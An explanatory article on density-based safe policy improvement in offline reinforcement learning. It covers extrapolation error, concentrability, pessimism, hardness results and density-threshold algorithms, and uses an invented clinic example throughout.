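# Density-based safety guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

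## What does it mean to improve a policy safely from recorded data?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner proceeds by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. An offline learner does not act until its training is over, which makes the approach attractive where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as is often the case in medicine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which the data are the treatment histories of real patients and the actions are their physicians' choices. It rules out letting a partially trained program treat anyone.

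The old policy usually works to some degree. Anyone who wants to replace it needs assurance, from its recorded data alone, that the new policy is not worse. This kind of guarantee is called safe policy improvement. One family of methods obtains it by letting the new policy differ from the old one only where there is enough data.

### A clinic as a decision process

Imagine a clinic that sees each patient once a month. The doctor notes whether the patient is stable, unstable or in crisis, and gives drug A or drug B. A month out of hospital counts as 1, a month in hospital as 0, and a patient who dies earns nothing further. (All the clinic's numbers here are invented.)

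The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. Real patients fit this last assumption imperfectly because much about their health is not observed. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the recorded data is called the behaviour policy, or the baseline when a new policy is compared with it.

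The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a patient whose first four months score 1, 1, 0, 1 has a return so far of 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 = 2.629. No patient's return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, an upper bound called V_max.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Suppose a stable patient is worth 8, and drug B brings two crisis patients in three back to stability while the third dies. Then Q(crisis, B) = 0 + 0.9 × (2/3 × 8) = 4.8. The best achievable Q-values satisfy a recursive equation,

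Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q\*(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state. Most value-based learners solve some version of it, and the maximum inside it is where offline learning runs into trouble.

### Why the best-looking action is often a lucky one

A plain learner estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded data and then solves the equation as if the estimates were exact. Suppose the clinic treated ten crises. Nine patients received drug B and six of them recovered, so the estimate for B is 4.8. The other patient received drug A and recovered, so the estimate for A is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The learner chooses A based on one patient. If three in ten patients actually recover on A, its value is 2.16.

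The mistake then raises the estimated value of treatments that can lead to a crisis. A treatment that sends one unstable patient in ten into crisis is overvalued by about 0.9 × 0.1 × (7.2 − 2.16) = 0.45, so the learner puts less weight on avoiding crises.

Estimates from small samples can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. If twenty treatments each work half the time and each is tried twice, the chance that at least one works both times is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness, in which the maximum may pick pairs of states and actions with "limited but rewarding samples".

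Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the wider problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They define it as unrealistic value estimates caused by a mismatch between the new policy's states and actions and those in the dataset. They list three sources. The dataset may have no data near a state-action pair, the recorded next states may misrepresent the true transition probabilities, and a neural network that fits the whole dataset evenly may fit poorly on the states and actions the new policy visits.

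In their most informative experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot, training at the same time with the same algorithm and data. Only one of them chose the actions that generated the data. The other did markedly worse in every trial, so poor data cannot be the whole explanation. A third agent was given a million transitions from an expert and soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on several Atari games, too, existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced their data.

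If an online learner overrates drug A, it gives the drug to the next few crisis patients, observes that they don't recover and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that optimism can even be useful online, because it leads the learner to try actions it hasn't explored. An offline learner gets no new patients whose outcomes could correct the error, and more computation on the same ten crises won't correct it either.

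A new policy also reaches new states, which adds to the difficulty of noisy values. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has the correct action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate ε. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the learner makes more. If the learner can collect the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, these terms are 4 and 0.2.

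### Three ways to measure how much data there is

Suppose the clinic's record holds n = 10,000 transitions, each a row with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of rows with that state and action. The action probability μ(a|s) is the share of visits to state s in which the clinic chose a. The visitation density μ(s,a) is the share of all rows that fall on the pair. (In continuous spaces it is a density in the strict sense.)

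| State | Drug | Visit count N(s,a) | Action probability μ(a\|s) | Visitation density μ(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | A | 6,300 | 0.90 | 0.6300 |
| Stable | B | 700 | 0.10 | 0.0700 |
| Unstable | A | 2,392 | 0.80 | 0.2392 |
| Unstable | B | 598 | 0.20 | 0.0598 |
| Crisis | A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Crisis | B | 9 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

The measures are related by μ(s,a) = μ(s) × μ(a|s), where μ(s) is the share of rows in state s. For drug B in a crisis, μ(s,a) is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Strictly, the two probabilities in the table are estimates, since the true μ describes the process that generated the rows. The count is about n times μ(s,a).

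Drug B is the clinic's normal choice in a crisis and an unusual one for stable patients, so the crisis pair looks nine times better supported if we judge by action probability. But the data include only nine patients for the crisis pair and 700 for the stable pair. A recovery rate of two thirds from nine patients has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while any rate from 700 patients has a standard error below 2 points. Liu and colleagues built small decision processes in which algorithms that check only the action probability fail for this reason, and proposed a threshold on μ(s,a) instead.

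### The guarantee

Write ρ(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and π_b for the behaviour policy. A method achieves safe policy improvement if the policy π that it returns satisfies

Pr[ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ζ is the acceptable loss, in units of return, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger loss. If the clinic's present policy has an average return of 7.0, then ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 mean that the new policy's average return is at least 6.5 with probability at least 95%. A tolerance of 10 would make the guarantee trivial, since no two policies in the clinic can differ by more than that. Copying the old policy satisfies the definition with ζ = 0, so the guarantee is only of interest if the new policy may also improve on the old one.

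Some proofs take the probability over the datasets that the behaviour policy might have produced. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead starts from a criterion that takes it over the environments that remain plausible given the one recorded dataset.

"Safe" in this definition means "not much worse on average than the old policy". In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning and consider only parameter uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true transition probabilities and rewards. If every patient now has a return of 7, a new policy that gives 95% of them 7.6 and the rest 0 counts as an improvement, because its average is 7.22. The definition accounts for accidents and forbidden actions only to the extent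 that the reward already penalizes them.

An average over many runs hides the unlucky cases that δ refers to. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and measured that policy's performance, repeating the procedure 100,000 times. Besides the mean, they reported the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean over a chosen percentage of the worst runs. Here the 1%-CVaR is the average performance of the worst 1,000 policies. It measures the effect of bad luck in the data, not how the worst-off patients fare under a single policy.

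On a 5 × 5 grid where moves sometimes don't have their intended result, the plain learner beat the behaviour policy on average, but its 1%-CVaR was poor, at times even with very large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained state-action pairs with only one or two visits, and the learner exploited them. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, the plain learner became safe at 100 trajectories. Since the grid and the learner were the same, this suggests that the cause was how the data were spread over actions.

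### Two early routes to a guarantee

The first route reweights the record. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory (a complete sequence of states, actions and rewards) by

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. But each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per step, so it can become very large over a long trajectory. If the new policy gives stable patients drug B nine times in ten and the clinic did so once in ten, each month in which a stable patient received drug B multiplies the weight by 9, and twenty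 such months multiply it by about 10¹⁹.

Standard confidence bounds depend on the largest value that could occur, even if it never does. In a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, the largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4. The largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the mean was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues derived a bound that cuts off the extreme values. Cutting them can only lower the mean, so the result is still a valid lower bound. On the same data, it was 0.154.

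*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned such bounds into a learning method. The user sets a minimum performance and a δ. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy on a fifth of the trajectories and tests it once on the rest. The data are split because testing two candidates on the same data can double the error rate, and a search considers far more than two. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". On the mountain car task, the version with the strict bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it produced a safe improvement with 900. Laroche and colleagues cite a later result that the data such methods require grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

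Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, objected that methods of this type either adopt a new policy wholesale or keep the old one, even if the data are plentiful in some states and thin in others. Their own method builds a model of the environment and attaches an error bound to each pair:

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) × log( |S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ),

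where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities lie within e(s,a) of the estimated ones for every pair, in total absolute difference. For the clinic, with death as a fourth state and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 for stable patients on drug A and 1.32 for crisis patients on drug B. For the single crisis patient on drug A it is 3.96, although two distributions can never differ by more than 2.

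The method then looks for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the worst environment that these bounds allow. Its main advance is that it evaluates both policies in the same environment, whereas earlier tests compared the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best. In one example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns 10 or −10, depending on an unknown transition, and a better policy earns 11 or −9. The earlier test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the better policy. Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies under the same transition and find a gain of 1 either way.

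They also proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Their practical substitute assumes that the transitions under the baseline's own actions contain no error, on the grounds that the baseline usually generated the data and so visited those state-action pairs often. They define the baseline as taking one fixed action per state. Laroche and colleagues, whose method SPIBB copies the old policy wherever visit counts are low, object that many baselines choose at random among all the actions. The assumption then removes the error from every pair, and the method becomes the same as the plain learner. In the clinic, it would assume that the one crisis patient who recovered on drug A shows exactly what drug A does.

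## Why does visitation density limit what recorded data can prove?

A learner can check its value estimates only against its dataset, but a new policy's return depends on the states and actions the policy will visit, which may be rare in that dataset. Proofs relate errors on the dataset to errors in the estimated return in two steps, and the density ratio appears in the second.

### Errors count where the new policy goes

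Let d_π(s,a) be the share of policy π's own visits that fall on a pair, with later visits discounted like later rewards. At γ = 0.9 the first month has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on. Let f be an estimate of π's Q-values. Its Bellman error is the amount by which f exceeds the reward plus the discounted value that f itself gives to what comes next:

err(s,a) = f(s,a) − r(s,a) − γ E[f(s′,a′)],

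where a′ is π's action in s′. The true Q-values have no Bellman error anywhere. For any other f, rearranging gives f(s₀,a₀) = err(s₀,a₀) + r₀ + γf(s₁,a₁) on average. Now substitute the same expression for f(s₁,a₁), then for f(s₂,a₂), and so on. What remains is the discounted sum of rewards, which is the true return, plus the discounted sum of errors. Hence

estimated ρ(π) − ρ(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d_π(s,a) err(s,a).

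Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a matching identity for two policies. Let π̂ be the learned policy, which takes the action that f rates highest, and let π_c be any policy it should match, such as the behaviour policy or the best policy. Then

ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) = 1/(1−γ) × [ Σ d_c(s,a) (f(s,a) − f(s,π̂)) − Σ d_c(s,a) err(s,a) + Σ d_π̂(s,a) err(s,a) ],

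where d_c and d_π̂ are the visits of the two policies and f(s,π̂) is the value that f gives to π̂'s action. This is the performance-difference identity in its general form. The first sum is never positive, because π̂ already takes the action with the highest f. So the learned policy can fall short of π_c only if f is too low on pairs that π_c visits or too high on pairs that π̂ visits.

### From the data's errors to the policy's errors

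The rows follow μ, not d_π, so a small average error on the data says little by itself. A change of measure supplies the link. Multiply and divide each term by μ(s,a):

Σ d_π |err| = Σ μ × (d_π/μ) × |err| ≤ C_π × Σ μ |err|.

Here C_π is the largest density ratio d_π(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all pairs.

The plain learner overestimated the value of drug A in a crisis by 7.2 − 2.16 = 5.04. If f has this error and no other, its average error on the data is only about 0.0005, because this state-action pair makes up just 0.0001 of the data.

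Now consider two new policies. One gives drug B to more stable patients, so that 14% of its visits fall on that pair where the record has 7%, and no other pair has a higher ratio. Its C_π is 2, and the estimate of its return is wrong by at most 10 × 2 × 0.0005 = 0.01. The other is careless with unstable patients and gives drug A in every crisis, so that 10% of its visits are to crisis patients on drug A. Its C_π is 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, and the bound is 5.04 on a scale from 0 to 10. The bound is also exact in this case, since all the error sits on the pair with the highest ratio. (Patients who have died need no data, because their value is known to be 0.)

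Regression controls squared errors, so the density ratio usually enters under a square root. For an estimate chosen from a set F of candidate functions, Jiang and Xie's bound on the error in the return is of the order

V_max/(1−γ) × √( C_π log(|F|/δ) / n ).

The data needed for a given accuracy therefore grow in proportion to C_π, so the careless policy needs 500 times as many rows as the other one.

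Visitation density still works far better than importance sampling, which reweights whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie compare the two on a problem with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses at random. For a policy that always takes the first action, the density ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 however long the task lasts, while the importance weight can reach 2^H over H steps, which is more than a million for H = 20. The density ratio is smaller because it pools all the histories that lead to the same state. Jiang and Xie add that the common practice of penalising the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old one's controls only the product of ratios used in importance sampling.

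### Why concentrability asks too much

Overestimates on the learned policy's own visits are the harder of the identity's two errors to control, because the learned policy depends on the data and nobody knows in advance what it will visit. The traditional remedy is to assume concentrability, meaning that the density ratio stays below one constant C for every policy, so the data cover whatever the learned policy visits.

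Liu and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify and often false. Physicians seldom choose treatments with a poor prognosis, so their records may contain few such decisions or none, and a policy that favours them has a huge or infinite density ratio. The same problem arises even in a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, or "arms". If the behaviour policy pulls the good arm 999 times in 1,000, the policy that always pulls it has a density ratio of about 1.001, and the data should make that arm easy to find. Yet C must be at least 1,000, because it must also bound the ratio for the policy that always pulls the bad arm.

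Longer tasks make the problem worse. If each sequence of actions leads to its own state, as in a tree, then two actions and 20 steps give more than a million end states. At least one of them must get less than a millionth of the dataset's rows, so C exceeds a million no matter how one collects the data. Jiang and Xie also describe an exception, the low-rank process, in which d hidden features determine the transitions. For such a process, there is always a data distribution that keeps C below d times the number of actions.

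A plain learner can do badly in the bandit, so the problem is not just loose proofs. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward, even when the best arm supplies at least 1/1.1 of the data, about 91%. For any dataset size from 500 up, there is a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 on which this learner's expected loss is close to 0.3. As in the clinic, a rarely tried action wins by luck, and covering the best arm well does not help a learner that trusts every average equally.

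### How pessimism reduces the demand to one policy

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate and choose the arm with the highest result. The penalty is large enough that the result probably lies below the true value. Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(log(2|A|/δ)/(2N(a))) for an arm with N(a) pulls. In the clinic's crises, with δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.48 for drug A and 0.49 for drug B. Subtracting it lowers drug A's estimated recovery rate from 1 to −0.48 and drug B's from 0.67 to 0.17, so the learner now chooses drug B.

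Let L(a) be the penalized estimate, a\* the best arm and â the chosen one. The true reward of â is at least L(â), and L(â) is at least L(a\*), because the learner chose the arm with the highest estimate. So the loss is at most the gap between a\*'s true reward and L(a\*). This bound does not depend on how well the data cover the other arms.

Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain an expected loss of order √(C\*/N) from N rows, up to a logarithmic factor, where C\* is the density ratio of the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case when C\* is 2 or more. Their guarantee also ensures that the learner competes with any arm the data include, even if the best arm hardly appears.

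Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to tasks with many steps. They call the error on the learned policy's visits spurious correlation, because the same accidents in the data shape both the estimates and the policy that exploits them. The error on the best policy's visits they call intrinsic uncertainty. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h it estimates the value of every pair, subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a) that exceeds the likely estimation error, and picks the best action. Since every estimate is then too low with high probability, the spurious term can only help. What remains is

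loss ≤ 2 Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)], averaged over the visits of the best policy.

The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by Γ_h before the penalty subtracts another Γ_h. The theorem assumes nothing about coverage, but if the data miss the best policy's path, the penalties along it are large and the bound is weak. Jin and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can remove the intrinsic part for processes linear in known features.

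A separate penalty for every pair is hard to compute outside such linear settings. A method from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Jiang and Xie explain in detail, applies pessimism to whole policies instead. For each policy, it keeps all the functions in F whose Bellman error on the data is small enough to be due to chance. It then scores the policy by the lowest return that any of these functions gives it. The policy's true Q-values are probably among the survivors, so the score is probably no higher than the true return. Choosing the policy with the highest score gives, for any comparison policy π_c,

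ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1−γ) × √( C_c log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where C_c is the density ratio of π_c alone, Π is the set of policies considered, and ≲ omits a constant factor. The learner does not have to know C_c.

If the data follow the behaviour policy's visits, that policy's density ratio is 1. Setting π_c to the behaviour policy then turns the bound into a safe policy improvement guarantee, with the right-hand side as the tolerance ζ. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that scores each policy by its worst-case difference from a reference policy, much as Petrik and colleagues do with the baseline. The policy it selects is never worse than the reference if the true environment is among the plausible ones.

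These theorems describe what the data can support, which a practical program may not achieve. Searching every policy and every function in F is infeasible when the sets are large. Jiang and Xie note that existing neural-network versions of these methods depart from the theory at points the proofs depend on. Liu and colleagues use a blunter form of pessimism, a density threshold that gives thinly covered pairs a value of 0.

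### When good coverage is still not enough

With few states, a learner can keep a table with one entry per state-action pair. With many, it must generalize from the states it has seen by choosing a function from a class F. The mildest useful assumption about F is realizability, meaning that F contains the true value function. Realizability and well-spread data are enough in ordinary supervised learning, but not in offline reinforcement learning.

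*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's Q-values are linear in d known features. It also assumes that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, meaning the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, the largest possible value. Even so, for horizon H, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

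The construction has H steps and two actions. Each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. One action always leads to the next special state, and the other leads from an ordinary state to another ordinary state. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m ordinary states' feature vectors, divided by √m. If each ordinary state has value v, the special state has value √m × v because value is linear in the features.

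The data contain only ordinary states. Their rewards are 0 until the last step, where they are +1 or −1 with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2). Each step back from the end multiplies the value by √m, so a policy that starts in the special state is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the learner has to detect a difference of m^(−H/2) in the mean final reward. With 20 features and 10 steps, the difference is 0.00001, and detecting it takes on the order of 10 billion samples.

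The special states have a density of 0 in the data, so the density ratio is infinite and a density-based proof would give no guarantee. Covering every feature did not make up for failing to cover these states. This left open whether full concentrability would be enough, and Chen and Jiang had conjectured in 2019 that it would not.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their problems, C is at most 16, there are two actions, and F consists of two functions, one of which is the Q-function for any given policy. Any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, has a loss on the order of 1/(1−γ) on some problem in the family. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of samples is enough.

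The learner in this construction chooses once, between a safe action of known value and a risky one. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the intermediate states. There are two versions of the problem:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of success from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of reaching final state Z from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
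| Better action | Safe | Risky |

All other transitions lead to a final state with no reward. The data cover the intermediate states evenly, including those outside the subset, which no policy can reach. In both versions, 1/8 of the transitions from the intermediate states end in success, 3/8 in Z and 1/2 in failure, so these totals cannot distinguish the versions. The rewards in Z would distinguish them, but they are missing from the data. The learner therefore has to work out which states belong to the subset. This requires seeing the same states repeatedly, which seldom happens when there are very many of them.

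The success rate would have been trivial to estimate if the data had included only reachable states. Foster and colleagues call the inclusion of unreachable states over-coverage. A real behaviour policy cannot record states that no policy can reach, so they also proved a bound for data that actual policies generate. Under this second bound, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially in C or 1/(1−γ).

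A stronger condition on F, Bellman completeness, removes the difficulty. It requires that for every f in F, the function r + γE[f(s′,a′)] is also in F, so that F contains the correct answer to each regression the learner performs. The bounds from Jiang and Xie above rely on this condition, though the pessimistic one needs it only for the comparison policy, as long as F contains the Q-values of all policies. Enlarging F helps realizability, but adding a single function can break completeness, so a bigger neural network is not necessarily safer.

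Completeness also reduces how much the data must cover. Only errors that functions in F can make still matter, so the data need to expose those errors but need not include every state-action pair. For linear functions, the data only need to cover the feature directions that the policy uses, even where the density ratio is infinite. The feature coverage that was insufficient in Wang and colleagues' construction is therefore sufficient once completeness holds. The raw density ratio is the right measure when nothing is known about how values at different states are related.

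Many practical methods estimate the best policy's Q-values directly, so it would be convenient if F had to contain only those. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this weaker realizability is insufficient, even with completeness and good coverage of the best policy. In their example, F has four functions and the best policy's density ratio is at most 2, but reaching a loss of ε requires on the order of (1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²) samples, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action.

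In their example, two opening actions differ in average reward by only Δ. The better one leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a state where the recorded action is best. The other leads to a state where one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1, and the data don't show which. A learner can know the value of every intermediate state exactly and still not know which opening action is safe. It has to either detect the difference in reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or find out where an opening action leads by observing the same intermediate state twice.

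Liu, Snyder and Wei split the loss into an estimation error and a term for the difficulty of choosing a policy that does well under every value function that is plausible given the data. They list three conditions for controlling each part. Any condition for one part can be combined with any for the other, and seven of the nine combinations are new. One condition that makes the choice easier is a penalty for departing from a given reference policy. When the penalty counts as part of the return, the number of samples needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the best earlier result. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times.

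## How does a density threshold produce a guarantee?

Liu and colleagues do not need to assume concentrability, because their algorithms assign a value of 0 to every state-action pair below the density threshold, which bounds the density ratio on the remaining pairs. They first called the algorithms "marginalized behavior supported" (MBS) because the threshold applies to μ(s,a) rather than μ(a|s). In the published version, they renamed the algorithms pessimistic policy iteration (PPI) and pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI).

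### The filter

Let μ̂(s,a) be an estimate of the visitation density. With few states, this is just the visit count divided by n. For a threshold b, the filter is

ζ(s,a) = 1 if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithms multiply Q-values by ζ whenever they look ahead to the next step. To evaluate a policy π, they use the filtered Bellman operator

(T_ζ^π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Σ π(a′|s′) ζ(s′,a′) f(s′,a′) ],

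where the sum runs over the actions a′. To search for the best action directly, they use

(T_ζ f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of ζ(s′,a′) f(s′,a′) ].

If ζ is 1 everywhere, both are the ordinary Bellman operators.

In the clinic, a threshold of b = 0.0005 corresponds to 5 rows out of 10,000. Only drug A in a crisis fails the test. The learner still fits a value of 7.2 to that pair, but no longer uses it to compute other values or choose a drug. If an unstable patient enters a crisis, the learner values that month and what follows at 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48 for the plain learner. In the crisis, the filtered values are 0 for drug A and 4.8 for drug B, so the learner chooses B.

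With a higher threshold of b = 0.01, or 100 rows, both drugs fail the test in a crisis, which makes a crisis look as bad as death. The learner will therefore avoid crises more than the evidence warrants. If a patient does reach one, both drugs have a filtered value of 0 and the choice between them is arbitrary, because the filter doesn't make the learner default to what the doctors did.

A value of 0 is pessimistic only because no return can be lower. Liu and colleagues assume that all Q-values lie between 0 and V_max, and one of them explicitly assumes non-negative rewards in a lecture, *Batch / Offline RL Policy Learning* (Brunskill, 2022). Suppose the clinic instead scored each month in hospital as −1 and every other month as 0. Then 0 would be the best possible value, and the learner would favor treatments that hardly anyone had tried. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this, provided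 that the constant is also added for the months after a patient's death. Otherwise the change also rewards survival, and a different policy may become optimal.

### Two algorithms

MBS policy iteration (MBS-PI) alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate the current policy π, it runs K regressions in a row. Each one computes a target for every row of the data,

r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) ζ(s′,a′) f(s′,a′),

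using the function f from the previous regression, and picks the function in F with the smallest squared error against these targets. The improvement step then searches a set Π of policies for the one with the highest average of Σ π(a|s) ζ(s,a) f(s,a) over the recorded states.

Each round of MBS Q-iteration (MBS-QI) is a single regression on the targets r + γ max ζ(s′,a′) f(s′,a′), with no separate evaluation step. The final policy takes the action with the highest filtered value in each state.

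Both algorithms are standard apart from ζ, and b is the only new setting. At b = 0 the filter does nothing. If b is higher than every density, the algorithms learn only the immediate rewards and the policy stays where it started. For discrete spaces, Liu and colleagues suggest b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of rows the user considers enough for a reliable estimate. After training, they suggest computing how often the new policy's actions pass the filter on the recorded states. If this share is very low, the filter has removed too much and the user should try a lower b.

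### Why the filter needs the state as well as the action

Several earlier methods set their threshold on the action probability instead. One is BCQL, the tabular form of Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Liu and colleagues' version looks ahead only to actions whose estimated probability μ(a|s) exceeds a threshold. In the clinic example, drug A in a crisis and drug B in stable patients both have an action probability of 0.10, so no such threshold can remove the first and keep the second.

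Estimating action probabilities from the data creates a further problem. If a state occurs only once, the estimated probability of the action taken there is 1, so a filter on these estimates is most permissive where there are the fewest data.

Liu and colleagues built two small decision processes to show the consequences, one of which is a combination lock with ten steps. At each step the behaviour policy is fairly likely to take a certain action, but it seldom takes the whole sequence. For example, an action probability of 0.5 would pass most thresholds, yet ten such choices in a row occur in fewer than one trajectory in a thousand. The data therefore contain few rewards from the state at the end of the sequence. Those rewards may be high by luck, and BCQL passes the overestimate back through the lock. Another method, BEAR, reduces to the same rule in its tabular form and fails in the same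 way.

The other process has only two steps and a rare transition. It is a problem for SPIBB, which follows the behaviour policy wherever visit counts are low. Liu and colleagues assume that nobody knows the behaviour policy exactly, as with doctors' decisions in medical records, so SPIBB has to estimate it from the same data. Brunskill explains that the behaviour policy's rare action has a random outcome and a random reward, so the estimated value of the behaviour policy can be too high. Copying an estimated policy does not protect against this overestimate.

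Success was measured by how many of 100 runs found the best policy at each of several dataset sizes. Both MBS algorithms succeeded on both problems. On the rare-transition problem, the other methods got worse as the dataset grew over a range of sizes. The rare transition did not appear at all in very small datasets, and in somewhat larger ones it appeared just often enough to mislead these methods. The error went away only with very large datasets.

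Liu and colleagues designed these problems to bring out the failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. One conference reviewer of the paper doubted that the failures are common. When a dataset consists of whole trajectories, each recorded next state is itself a recorded state and should be about as frequent as the one before it. The state part of the filter would then have little to remove, especially if each action has only one possible outcome. The objection is weaker where chance or a long series of choices leads from common states to rare ones, as in the clinic's data, which has 2,990 rows for unstable patients and 10 for the crises that sometimes follow.

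### The extra action in the proof

The filtered operator for π does not compute π's value in the real environment, since it replaces some values with 0. Liu and colleagues found a process in which its result is exact. They add one action to every state, which leads to a new state with no reward and no exit. They then define a cut-off version of π, written Ξπ, that keeps π's probabilities on pairs that pass the filter and moves all the remaining probability to the extra action:

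Ξπ(a|s) = ζ(s,a) π(a|s) for each ordinary action a,

Ξπ(extra action|s) = Σ π(a|s) (1 − ζ(s,a)).

The extra action has value 0, as does a filtered pair, so the solution of f = T_ζ^π f is the true Q-function of Ξπ in the enlarged process. This process is only a tool for the analysis, and the algorithms never use it.

The real return of the learned policy π̂ is at least the return of its cut-off version, because whatever happens after a filtered pair is worth at least 0. For the comparison policy π_c the proof needs the opposite, namely that cutting it off does not cost much. This holds if π_c seldom visits filtered pairs. Liu and colleagues measure how often it does so by the escape probability,

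(1−γ) Σ γ^h Pr(the pair at step h fails the filter), summed over all steps h,

and write ε_ζ for an upper limit on it. Despite the name, this is a discounted share of visits. If every patient passes through a filtered pair in the first month and never again, every trajectory has escaped, but the escape probability is only 0.1 at γ = 0.9. Each visit costs at most V_max, so cutting off π_c costs at most V_max ε_ζ/(1−γ).

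It remains to compare the two cut-off policies with each other. Wherever a pair fails the filter, both take the extra action, whose value contains no error. Only the errors on the other pairs matter, and there the estimated density is at least b. Let U be an upper bound on the density with which any policy can visit any pair at any step. Then on every pair that passes the filter,

(density of the policy's visits) / μ̂(s,a) ≤ U/b = C.

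This is the bound needed for the change of measure from data to policy. It follows from the choice of b and requires no assumptions about the policies the learner might consider.

### The theorem, term by term

Assume that the n rows are independent draws from μ. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the policy π̂ from MBS-PI satisfies

ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 47 C V_max √( ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ) / (1−γ)³
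+ (8C√ε_F + 6C V_max ε_μ) / (1−γ)³
+ (2C ε_Π + 3γ^(K−1) V_max) / (1−γ)²
+ V_max ε_ζ / (1−γ)

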